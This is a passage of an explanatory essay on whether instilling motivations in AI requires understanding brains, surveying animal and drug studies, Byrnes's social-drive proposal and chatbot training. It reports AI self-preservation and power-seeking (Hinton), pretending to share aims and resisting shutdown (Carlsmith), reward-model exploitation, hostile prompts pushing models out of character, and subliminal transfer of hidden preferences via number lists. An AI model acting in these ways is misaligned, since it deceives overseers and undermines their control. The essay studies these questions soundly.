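Ngo thought Turner's words "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for so complex a subject, since people can disagree about whether a method is roundabout or specifies something directly. Another critic argued that evolution had solved most of the problem before the cortex existed, since simple organisms already regulated their energy and avoided harm. When larger brains evolved, they learned to predict signals from these older control systems, so many concepts that matter for survival became connected to the body as they formed. As evidence, he pointed out that merely imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers a bodily fear reaction.

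Turner answered that he knew of no evidence that such connections reach abstract concepts reliably. When another commenter proposed that rough innate detectors might stand in for the concepts, Turner asked for a specific detector that would explain why people care so consistently about punishing cheats, and couldn't think of a plausible one himself. He also pointed out that imprinting depends on things an animal can see, which are not inaccessible in his sense of the word.

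With a thought assessor, the two positions look closer than their proponents suggest. Before the child in the example had learned anything, no circuit in her brain responded to the thought of a wasp. After nine occasions, one did. The genome had built both the assessor and the reaction it controls. Turner is right about what a fixed circuit can contain at the start, and his critics are right that genes can still influence what a person later feels about an abstract idea. The remaining disagreement is about how precisely genes can do this. No one has shown how a brain gets from bodily signals to something as specific as being cheated, and Byrnes doubts that the genome could make people want social status in particular. He thinks people want it because of a broader drive that also leads them to follow norms and seek credit.

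### Evolution and the engineer

Evolution gave animals drives without anyone understanding how their brains work. This is weaker evidence against the middle reading of the claim than it seems, because evolution didn't have to produce a particular intended motivation, and it had hundreds of millions of years to eliminate animals whose motivations served them badly. The resulting drives could also be so imprecise that a gosling can imprint on a boot and follow it as it grows up.

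Dog breeders are a closer comparison because they had a goal. They bred border collies to round up sheep by keeping the dogs that did it well, and they needed no neuroscience. It took many generations, and a collie without sheep may try to round up children. Breeders choose among the dogs they get and don't write the mechanism, so breeding is more like training than direct programming.

An engineer could deliberately use the genome's method. To make an AI value human flourishing, Byrnes suggested having it watch many videos while people mark the moments that show good examples of flourishing. Those marks would train a thought assessor, whose output would later serve as the AI's reward. He called the approach lousy but gave it more than zero chance of working.

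For the bird machine, somebody could watch its video and press a key whenever a bird appears. An assessor would learn to predict the key presses from the 4,096 unlabelled numbers in the machine's world model. The engineer could use this assessor to score plans, because it could also respond when the machine imagines a bird, whereas the recogniser in the earlier formula could judge only camera images. But if every bird in the video was near water, the assessor might give half its weight to ponds, just as the child might have learned to flinch at gardens.

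The engineer has an advantage over the genome, which has to fix its wiring before learning starts, as Bostrom's programmer had to fix the goal. The engineer can wait until the machine has learned, see which numbers the assessor relies on, test it on a pond without birds, and correct the weights before connecting them to the reward. How well this works depends on the tools available for inspecting networks.

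Byrnes warns against relying too heavily on such inspection. Some of what a capable system learns may be impossible to put into words, like the habits of a charming salesperson. Studying one entry in its world model carefully doesn't help much when there are millions. A company that keeps stopping its AI to examine it may also lose to a competitor that doesn't. And a brain-like machine would keep learning, so an assessor that responded to birds when the engineer checked it in May might respond to something else by August.

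## Altering drives in living brains and copying them into machines

An engineer who corrects the weights of a trained network is in much the same position as a researcher working on an adult animal, whose brain already contains its drives and a good deal of learning. Neuroscientists have changed what such animals want by activating particular cells or adding a gene, and doctors have changed what their patients want, sometimes unintentionally. In most of these cases, it is fairly clear what the scientists or doctors knew beforehand.

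### Hunger in well-fed mice

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Yexica Aponte and colleagues in Scott Sternson's laboratory reported that they could make mice eat by shining light into their brains. AgRP neurons are cells in the hypothalamus that become active when the body is short of food. The researchers gave these cells the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein from algae that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it.

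Activating only 800 of the cells made the mice eat voraciously within minutes, without any training or earlier experience of the light. They ate more when more of the cells responded to the light, when the light flashed faster and when it stayed on longer. The light made them eat but not drink, so the researchers had increased one drive rather than making the animals more eager in general.

Researchers had supposed that AgRP neurons cause eating by blocking the "stop eating" signal from neighbouring POMC neurons. *How to control eating behavior--in mice*, an article from AOCS, a society of oil chemists, describes how Sternson tested this in mice with genetic abnormalities that shut off the POMC pathway. These mice overate too, so Sternson had to look for another route from the cells to the behaviour. Five years later, *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement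 signal* still called it unclear how the brain turns nutritional signals into a desire to eat.

Aponte and her colleagues therefore succeeded without knowing how their method worked beyond the first step. They only had to know which cells to activate, which gene distinguished those cells from their neighbours, and whether activating them would increase or decrease eating, although other researchers had spent many years finding the cells. Their success counts against the middle reading of the claim if that reading requires understanding the whole mechanism. But the mice already had a hunger drive, so nobody had to build one.

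### A receptor gene and a preference for one mate

Male prairie voles usually form a lasting bond with a mate. Male meadow voles, which look much the same, live alone and mate with many females. In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues tried to give meadow voles the prairie voles' preference for one mate.

Prairie voles were known to have more receptors called V1aR than meadow voles do in the ventral pallidum, a part of the brain's reward system. These receptors respond to the hormone vasopressin, and a drug that blocks them there stops prairie voles from bonding. Lim and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of adult male meadow voles.

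1. In 11 males the gene reached its target and roughly tripled the number of receptors, to about the level found in prairie voles.
2. Another 11 received an irrelevant gene in the same place. In nine more, the injection missed the region, and the researchers used these animals as a further control group.
3. Each male spent 24 hours with a sexually receptive female.
4. For the next three hours he could move freely between her and an unfamiliar female, while an observer who didn't know which gene he had received timed how long he huddled with each.

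All 11 males with the extra receptors huddled longer with their partner than with the stranger, compared with 12 of the 20 control animals. If each male had been equally likely to prefer either female, all 11 would prefer the partner in about one of every 2,048 experiments. The treated males spent no more time with the stranger than the controls did, so they had not become friendlier to every female. When Lim and colleagues gave the animals a drug that blocks a dopamine receptor and repeated the test, the preference disappeared, as it does in prairie voles.

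The added gene contains no information about any particular female. Lim and colleagues suggest that mating activates the reward system while the male recognises his partner's smell, and that the extra receptors help the brain to associate the two. If so, the gene gives the male a way to form an attachment, and his experience determines which female he attaches to, much as Byrnes's thought assessors would connect an innate reaction to a learned pattern. The experiment worked without anyone having confirmed this hypothesis.

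The treated males did not become typical prairie vole fathers. They approached pups sooner and stayed near them longer, but they did not retrieve them sooner or spend more time licking, grooming or huddling with them. Bonding with a mate and caring for young seem to use the same receptor in different circuits, so copying "monogamy" would require copying at least two circuits.

*Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species* describes a later experiment that did the reverse. Researchers reduced the receptor in the ventral pallidum of male prairie voles and the partner preference vanished, which strengthens the case that the receptor matters. But Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, found that receptor density was only weakly associated with how individual prairie voles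 behaved. A review, *Individual Differences in Social Behavior and Cortical Vasopressin Receptor*, accepts that the ventral pallidum explains the difference between vole species but concludes that the mechanism does not seem to be general.

Lim and colleagues had also suggested that a cause of the difference was probably a stretch of repetitive DNA beside the gene, which prairie voles have and meadow voles almost entirely lack. In 2006 Sabine Fink and her colleagues looked for it in many other vole species and found it in most, including promiscuous ones.

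Research on oxytocin, a related hormone, produced a similarly surprising result. In earlier experiments, a drug that blocked oxytocin stopped female prairie voles from forming a preference for a partner. But according to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, voles bred without working oxytocin receptors still formed pair bonds. They may have compensated while growing up. In any case, a researcher can find a change that reliably alters a motivation and still be wrong about what the motivation normally depends on.

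### Gift-giving in fruit flies

Males of the fruit fly *Drosophila subobscura* court females by regurgitating food and passing it to them mouth to mouth. Males of *Drosophila melanogaster*, the usual laboratory species, sing by vibrating a wing and offer no food. The two species' lineages separated 30 to 35 million years ago. In 2025 a Japanese team reported that it had transferred the food-giving behaviour to *D. melanogaster* by changing the activity of a single gene.

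According to the research institute NICT (2025), the researchers found the cells involved by engineering *subobscura* flies so that heat would activate different groups of neurons in different animals. They then compared the brains of the flies that regurgitated with the brains of those that didn't, which led them to a cluster of 16 to 18 neurons that produce insulin. In *subobscura* males, but not in *melanogaster*, these cells also make FruM, a protein that helps to give a male fly's brain its male form.

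Tanaka, Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-species implementation of an innate courtship behavior*, then changed the level of FruM in both species. Without FruM, the insulin cells of *subobscura* did not grow their usual extensions and the males stopped giving gifts. Adding FruM to the same cells in *melanogaster* made them grow long extensions and form working connections, and the flies regurgitated more.

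NICT describes the result as a gift-giving ritual that the species had never performed. In their own summary, Tanaka and colleagues more cautiously report "increased regurgitation". A fly that regurgitates more doesn't necessarily have a new desire to feed a female. The likely targets of the new connections include the neurons that move the mouthparts, so the experiment may have added an action to an existing courtship drive.

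The team had to know a lot about where to intervene. IFLScience's *single gene swap transfers a behavior between two species* notes that Ryoya Tanaka had studied courtship in these flies for nearly a decade. But the team did not have to design the new circuit. They switched on a protein, and the cells used their own growth programme to find their targets.

### Parental care in mice

Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while fathers look after them. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard identified cells that help determine whether a mouse attacks pups or cares for them. Earlier researchers had found that damage to the medial preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, stopped rats from caring for their young. Dulac's group looked there for cells that became active when mice cared for pups, and found that many of these cells made a signalling molecule called galanin.

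When the researchers destroyed many of these cells, mothers, fathers and virgin females largely stopped caring for pups. When they activated the cells with light in virgin males, the males groomed pups instead of attacking them. The researchers had changed how adult animals responded to infants without changing their upbringing or rewarding them.

In 2018 the group traced the cells' connections to other regions. Activating the branch to the periaqueductal gray increased grooming. Activating the branch to the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine cells, made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups, but didn't make them groom more. Activating a third branch reduced their interest in other adults. Caring for a pup and being willing to work to reach one are therefore partly separate, even though both seem to belong to a single instinct.

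In 2021 the same laboratory reported that other hypothalamic cells promote attacks on pups. A mouse has circuits for both caring for pups and attacking them, and its sex, hormones and experience affect which behavior prevails. An engineer who wanted only the caring circuit would need to know whether it works properly without the attack circuit.

### Gambling and a taste for Johnny Cash

Parkinson's disease kills dopamine cells, and many patients take dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly, to help with movement. In 2005 neurologists at the Mayo Clinic described 11 patients who had developed a gambling problem while taking these drugs. In several of them, the gambling stopped after doctors reduced or withdrew the drug.

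Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in 2010. They found compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour in 17.1% of those taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them. A survey at a single time can't show that the drugs caused all of the difference, since doctors may prescribe them to different kinds of patient. The cases in which the behaviour stopped when the treatment did are better evidence that the drugs caused it.

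Doctors didn't intend these effects. The drugs seem to increase something like Berridge's "wanting". They don't contain a goal, and a patient's circumstances and habits help to determine whether the increased wanting leads to gambling or shopping. Some patients have reported that they kept gambling without enjoying it much.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient who acquired a much more specific interest, a preference for Johnny Cash's music. Mr B., a Dutch man of 59, had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, the region where dopamine affects the pursuit of rewards. The doctors set the stimulator to 5 volts and 185 pulses a second, and later added behavioural therapy. Within six months his symptoms had gone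 from extremely severe to mild.

Mr B. had never cared much about music, and for decades he had preferred the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. He liked Cash's later, fuller voice best. But whenever the stimulator ran down or was accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites again.

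Mantione and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that the stimulation directly affected his taste. They also consider that Cash's music may have suited him because he had become more confident. He called himself "Mr. B. II" and felt like the hero of a film when he played the songs. They reject the idea that the music was a new compulsion, because he enjoyed it and felt no anxiety when someone prevented him from listening.

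Discover's *Brain Stimulation Makes Man A Johnny Cash Fan?* is more sceptical. It questions why the patient came to like Cash in particular, and whether any effective treatment for the disorder might have had the same result. It also notes that nobody tested the reversal by switching the current off without the patient knowing. A patient who knows his stimulator is off may return to his old music for reasons other than the loss of stimulation.

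Even if the current did cause the change, none of its settings referred to music, and the doctors could not have chosen which singer he would like by adjusting the pulse rate. They knew enough about the nucleus accumbens to treat his disorder, but they could not predict a musical taste or produce the same one in the next patient.

### Semaglutide and the craving for alcohol

Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Doctors first used semaglutide for diabetes and then for weight loss. Animal experiments suggested that such drugs also reduce drinking. The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *GLP-1 Drug Semaglutide (Ozempic, Wegovy) Reduced Heavy Drinking & Craving* reports that many patients had obtained prescriptions to reduce their drinking before any regulator had approved that use.

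Christian Hendershot and his colleagues tested semaglutide's effect on drinking in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025). They randomly assigned 48 adults who had alcohol use disorder but weren't seeking treatment to nine weeks of low-dose semaglutide or placebo. Neither the participants nor the staff knew who got which. In a laboratory drinking session, those on semaglutide drank less than those on placebo. Their weekly craving also fell more, and they had fewer drinks on days when they drank. But they drank on just as many days, and their average number of drinks per calendar day did not change significantly.

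A larger Danish trial, *Once weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (2026), gave a higher dose for 26 weeks to people with obesity who wanted treatment for their drinking. All participants could also have cognitive behavioural therapy. NIH's *GLP-1 plus therapy can reduce heavy drinking* reports that 88 of the 108 participants completed the trial, and that craving fell more in the semaglutide group. According to the trade journal AJMC's *GLP-1s Reduce Heavy Drinking Days in Patients With Obesity, Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026), the main result was that the share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points on semaglutide and 26.4 on placebo. The drug itself therefore accounted for about 15 points of the reduction.

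Doctors can now deliberately produce an effect that people first noticed by chance, though not in every patient. Researchers know which receptor the drug activates but are still working out how this reduces a craving for alcohol. Of these cases, this is probably the clearest evidence against the middle reading. But it shows only that people can weaken a motivation this way, and creating one may be harder.

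### Where the object of a new motivation comes from

An intervention can change how strongly an animal or person wants something without specifying what they want. In the cases above, something else usually determined what they wanted.

| Intervention | Did anyone intend the effect? | What changed | What supplied the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on hunger neurons | Yes | Appetite | The mouse's existing ability to recognise food |
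| Receptor gene in voles | Yes | Attachment to a mate | The female he had just lived with |
| FruM in fly neurons | Yes | Regurgitation | Existing courtship and feeding circuits |
| Light on galanin neurons | Yes | Care of pups | The mouse's existing response to pups |
| Dopamine agonists | No | Pursuit of rewards | The patient's habits and surroundings |
| Stimulation of the nucleus accumbens | No | Love of one singer's music | Possibly a song on the radio |
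| Semaglutide | At first no, later yes | Craving for alcohol | An existing habit |

Every effect that researchers planned from the start concerned food, mates or young, and most of the machinery for these had already evolved. The one new interest as specific as birdwatching appeared by accident in one patient. Nobody has yet chosen a learned subject in advance and made an animal or person interested in it by altering the brain directly.

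The vole experiment suggests how somebody might try to instill an interest in herons. A researcher could strengthen whatever associates reward with a current experience, then make sure the experience involved herons. This would combine direct programming with teaching. The researcher would have to control what the subject was attending to at the time, since a vole that had spent the 24 hours with another female would presumably have preferred her.

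### Hinton's maternal instinct

The parental circuits in mice are relevant to a proposal Geoffrey Hinton made at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He doesn't think people can deal with this by trying to dominate machines cleverer than themselves. He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct, because a mother controlled by her baby is the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

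He also argued that the instinct might last. A very intelligent machine might be able to rewrite its own motivations, but one that cared about people would not want to stop caring, since it would foresee that people could die as a result. The argument seems sound, but it also applies to any other goal, including a bad one, so getting the instinct right at the start matters more.

Hinton admitted at the conference that he didn't know how to do this technically. He has since repeated the proposal, and told the Financial Times in September 2025 that people should aim for the kind of relationship a mother and baby have. In these remarks he explains why he wants such an instinct but doesn't provide a reward function or a circuit that would produce one.

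The comparison has limits even as a description of what to build. A baby's cry affects its mother because she already has circuits that respond to it, so the baby's control depends on circuits that engineers don't know how to make. Mothers also overrule babies all the time. An AI that treated people as infants wouldn't neglect them, but it might restrict what they do to keep them safe.

### Chemistry, function and the hungry octopus

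The philosopher and cognitive scientist Paul Thagard objected that machines lack the chemistry and brain circuits that produce care. In mammals, hormones such as oestrogen, prolactin and oxytocin help prepare a mother's brain for her young, and they act on circuits like the one Dulac's group studied. If care consists of these processes, Hinton's proposal is impossible for a silicon machine.

Functionalists would deny that care consists of them. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its interactions with other states. In a 1967 paper, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the same mental state can occur in very different physical systems, an idea now called multiple realizability. Hunger was one of his examples. If a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry, and the physical and chemical states behind their hunger differ, hunger can't be identical to either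 of those states. By the same reasoning, a machine might care for people without oxytocin.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that the octopus example compares psychological states loosely and brain states finely. Octopus hunger may not be the same state as ours when described in more detail, and the two brains may have more in common when described more loosely. Thagard himself argued in 2022 that real information processing needs energy, and that the amount depends on the material, so a function that is possible in principle might be impractical in some physical systems. His point is fair, but it doesn't show that care in particular would take too much energy for a computer.

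The dispute also depends on what one wants from the copy. Whether a machine could feel love may well depend on what it is made of, and functionalists have not settled that question. But Hinton needs only a machine that notices when people are in danger and works to protect them, and that role does not obviously require a hormone.

Thagard's objection is still useful in a weaker form, because the chemicals have effects that a designer might overlook. A hormone can act on many circuits at once and keep a mother attentive for weeks after the birth that triggered its release. An engineer could reproduce both effects with a slowly changing variable that many parts of a program read, but only after finding out that the effects matter. Under functionalism, a designer doesn't need to copy the parts but still has to work out the function, and nobody has yet described the function of maternal care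 precisely enough to program it.

### Byrnes's plan to adapt human social drives

Byrnes has spent years on this problem for human kindness in general. He assumes that somebody will discover how the human cortex learns and build an AI on the same principles, and he asks what reward function its programmers should write. The human reward function sometimes produces compassion and honesty, so he proposes to work out how and adapt the relevant parts.

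*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes four innate rewards that Byrnes thinks people have. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval Reward is the special case in which the friend's feelings are about oneself. Both have a reversed form for enemies. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes it pleasant to annoy an enemy. He would leave the reversed forms out of an AI.

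He doesn't think sympathy alone would be safe. A powerful machine that only wanted people to feel good might put everyone on a heroin drip, the same kind of outcome that he feared from LeCun's design. In people, approval works against this, because it develops into pride and respect for other people's wishes. A simple formula shows how the two might combine:

score = s × F + A

F is how good a plan would make a person feel, A is how people the machine admires would feel about the machine if it carried out the plan, and s is the strength of sympathy. Byrnes doesn't give this formula, and the numbers below are invented.

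| Plan | F | A | Score if s = 1 | Score if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a man with his garden | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| Put him on a heroin drip | 10 | −8 | 2 | 22 |

The machine helps in the garden as long as s is below about 2.2. Byrnes similarly argues that some range of settings should let sympathy matter without overwhelming everything else, though he doesn't know what the range is. The range could also change. If the machine invented a drug with an F of 100, it would choose the drug whenever s was above about 0.14, so a setting of 1 would no longer be safe. However, pride might not work like a term in a sum, since many honest people never consider certain actions, whatever they stand to gain.

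Byrnes warns against "slavishly copying" human social instincts. These instincts normally come with a human body, culture and rate of growing up, all of which an AI would lack. They also produce bloodlust and status-seeking, which would be undesirable in a machine. But removing the bad parts could have side effects. Byrnes has suggested that a sense of fairness may grow out of the same innate reactions as jealousy, in which case an AI without jealousy might not care about fairness either.

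He doesn't think a good upbringing could replace the drives. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, and some of the animals have grown up to maul someone. A machine without the right innate reactions would be even less likely to respond to affection as a child does.

He discusses several ways the plan could fail even with the right drives. The machine might extend its sympathy to the wrong things. People seem to have innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch, which usually respond to other people but can also respond to a teddy bear. If a machine cared too much about teddy bears, it might give them resources that people needed. It might also care as little about people as most of us do about bacteria. Or it could respect social norms at every step while slowly shifting them towards the heroin drip.

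Byrnes is also unsure whether a mind would stay decent if it had great power. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and ashamed, but a superintelligent machine could make plans in which nobody would ever catch it. On the other hand, he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and annoying people hardly bothers him when he is confident that he's right. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as honest. He thinks motives like that could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if developers set them up in the right way.

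This affects which of the two routes Byrnes would use to give an AI a lasting interest in honesty. If an AI wants the approval of a man named Hugh, it will probably learn to seem honest to Hugh, because that is what Hugh reacts to. Byrnes has more hope for an AI that innately dislikes confusion and comes to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully. He concedes that an engineer who knew nothing about people would never think of such a convoluted plan. The plan might be dangerously fragile, or it might be a sign that there are other good designs still undiscovered.

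To write the code, programmers would need to find the machine's learned concepts of human feelings and label them. They could give the machine emotions and link them to its concept of other people's emotions, or they could let it learn from films and then search its network for the right patterns. Byrnes leans towards the second approach, with reservations. Films could train sympathy but not approval, since nobody in a film has feelings about the machine, so it would also have to talk to live people. Programmers could choose whom the machine admires, which is an advantage they would have over parents.

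### How much of the circuit is enough

Nobody is likely to understand human social drives completely before somebody wants to build such a machine. Byrnes thinks researchers might realistically hope to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for four-fifths of the behaviour. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who heads the non-profit Convergent Research, also thinks partial knowledge may be enough.

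The animal experiments support this view up to a point, since the researchers who changed voles and mice understood only a small part of the circuits involved. But they could rely on the rest of the animal. One receptor gene was enough to change the meadow voles because they already had a dopamine system, a memory for smells and a brain that connected the two. Lim and colleagues stress that a single gene has its effect only within existing biological pathways. Copying only the receptor into a program would do nothing, because the program would lack those pathways.

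Partial knowledge is therefore more useful for adjusting a drive than for building one. A network that has learned from human writing may already represent other people's feelings quite well, so building a drive into it would take less knowledge of neuroscience than building one into a program that starts with nothing. Leaving out an unknown part could also do harm that appears only later. If fairness does depend on jealousy, for example, a machine built without jealousy might turn out to be unfair.

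### Carlsmith's case for motivations that aren't human-like

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that safe AI needs to resemble people very closely. He wrote his essay on the subject shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, partly in response to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training gives an AI a messy mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would leave nothing people value.

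Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that pursues its own long-term vision of the world as hard as it can, because even a small error in that vision could be disastrous. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, and that the important motivation for such AIs is to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. The refusal could rest on concepts quite unlike ours, as long as it works in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets.

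He compares this to image-recognition programs. They can make mistakes no person would make, for example when somebody has altered a picture to fool them, yet many are reliable enough to use. He also suspects that current AIs are less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares believe. These AIs learn from a huge amount of human writing and acquire concepts such as honesty early in training, whereas evolution couldn't give early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no such concept.

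Carlsmith and Byrnes disagree less than they seem to. Both want an AI that rejects some actions whatever they would achieve, and Byrnes values approval mainly because he hopes it will produce that kind of refusal. They differ partly because Carlsmith is writing about networks trained on human text, while Byrnes is writing about a brain-like learner that would otherwise behave like a ruthless sociopath. If Carlsmith is right about those networks, making them safe doesn't require copying a human drive or studying the brain.

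He himself warns that the stranger an AI's motivations are, the harder it is for people to predict how it will apply them in a new situation, or to tell whether it is only pretending to share their aims. He calls it extremely dangerous to trust that smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives will refuse power, and thinks that anyone forced to do so should move quickly to a safer arrangement.

His worry supports the weak reading of the claim. Suppose the bird machine valued a certain texture that feathers happen to have, and also stopped whenever a warden told it to. It could be a good companion at the reedbed for years, but someone who had watched it only there wouldn't know what it might do in a shop selling pillows with the same texture.

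## Training interests into a network without knowing how it stores them

Today's chatbots get their motivations mostly from training, and their developers usually can't say which of a network's billions of numbers produce a given motivation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed this training approach as early as 1950. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to program an adult mind.

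### Turing's child machine

Turing supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped it had so little mechanism that people could easily program something like it. He assumed that educating the program would then take about as much work as educating a human child.

Part of that education would be rewards and punishments, much as in reinforcement learning. Turing tried this with a simple child machine and taught it a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

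Turing expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. The main question about training is how widely those predictions hold. If they hold only in situations like the lessons, the weak reading of the claim is right.

The notebook resembles Byrnes's learning subsystem without the steering subsystem. In Turing's plan, the teacher supplies the rewards instead of a steering subsystem. Turing also compared the search for a good child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. Animal breeders had long selected by judgement, and a few years later a Soviet geneticist did the same under controlled conditions.

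### Tame foxes

In 1959 Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for friendliness towards people. At first, most reacted to a gloved hand with fear, aggression or both. According to *Human Social Evolution*, the breeders selected the tamest 10% or so of each generation. They didn't train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that friendliness would depend more on breeding than on upbringing. Several generations later, most of the foxes approached people willingly. *Being a Dog* reports that the selected foxes also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

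The fox breeders needed good records and a test for friendliness, but no theory of the fox's brain. *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes*, published in 2007, still describes the molecular mechanisms behind the behaviour of domestic dogs as unknown and looks for clues in the foxes.

The breeders may have adjusted existing motivations without creating a new one. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* concludes that domestication mostly changes how readily an animal shows a behaviour. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for less fear of people, the birds became calmer and explored less, but were as eager as before to perch and bathe in dust. A fox that has lost its fear may simply direct its existing sociability towards people.

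The foxes also changed in ways that nobody had selected for. Some had floppy ears, curly tails or shorter snouts, and they mated more often and less seasonally. It is uncertain how much of this the selection caused, because the founders came from stock that people had already farmed for about 50 years. *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, and considers the evidence for a general set of domestication traits problematic. Side effects like these are also the main difficulty in training a network, where they can affect what the system pursues.

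### From predicting text to a character

Suppose a company wants a chatbot with an interest in birds. A typical procedure has four steps.

1. In pretraining, the developers start with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. They train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can then continue a birdwatcher's diary or a complaint about pigeons equally well.
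2. The developers collect several thousand conversations in which an assistant behaves as they intend. When a user mentions a walk by the canal, for example, the assistant asks what was on the water. Further training, or fine-tuning, makes such answers more likely.
3. The network writes two answers to the same message and a person chooses the better one. From many such choices, a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score.
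4. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

The reward model usually assumes that the probability of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the question about the canal scores 1.5 and a polite farewell scores 0.5, the predicted probability that a person will choose the question is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the person chooses it, training widens the gap between the scores in proportion to the remaining 27%. Training hardly changes scores that already predict people's choices well.

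In the last step, the developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the network they had after step 2:

score = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the answer before and after reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made the question about the canal 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, its score falls from 1.5 to 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.2. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to find strange answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, just as Hibbard's machine would have found animatronic faces.

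A hand-written reward function for birds needed a way to recognise birds, but here the people who compare answers use their own concept of a bird. The developers have to understand the learning algorithm and know what behaviour they want, but they don't have to know how the network represents a bird.

Training avoids direct programming, so its success doesn't count against the claim that programming a mind's interests requires a low-level understanding of minds and brains. But if people can give a machine the motivation they want by training it, it matters much less whether they could also have programmed that motivation.

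### A constitution for Claude

People take a long time to compare hundreds of thousands of answers, and their choices don't include their reasons. In 2022 Anthropic published a method that replaces many of these judgements with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses the principles to choose the better of two answers, many times over, and the developers train the reward model on those choices.

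Anthropic calls the list of principles a constitution, and published one for its chatbot Claude in May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had difficulty applying the early instructions to situations they didn't cover. The replacement, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), therefore explains the company's reasons at length, though it still contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, both to generate examples and to rank answers.

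In *Claude's new constitution*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) puts the constitution's length at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. He also recounts how part of the story became public early, when Richard Weiss got a new Claude model in late 2025 to reproduce a long description of its own values that was not in its instructions. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the description in training. The model had evidently memorised much of the text, but this does not prove that it acted on it, since a person can recite a code of conduct and ignore it. Anthropic itself accepts, in its own *Claude’s new constitution*, that Claude's answers may not always live up to the document.

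Outsiders can't examine most of Anthropic's training, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete method of their own in *Open Character Training*. They wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one, and trained three openly available models on them. The training data included the models' own reflections on their character. The team measured the results by which traits each model chose to express, not only by how it described itself. The trained models were harder to push out of character with hostile prompts than models given a character by an instruction or by altering the network's activity as it ran.

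The method worked for malevolence as well as care, which shows how little it depends on the content of the character. A company could presumably write a twelfth constitution for a keen birdwatcher. The resulting model's behavior when nobody has mentioned birds would determine whether it had an interest in them or only talked like someone who did.

### Owls hidden in lists of numbers

Training can also install a preference that nobody put in the examples. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

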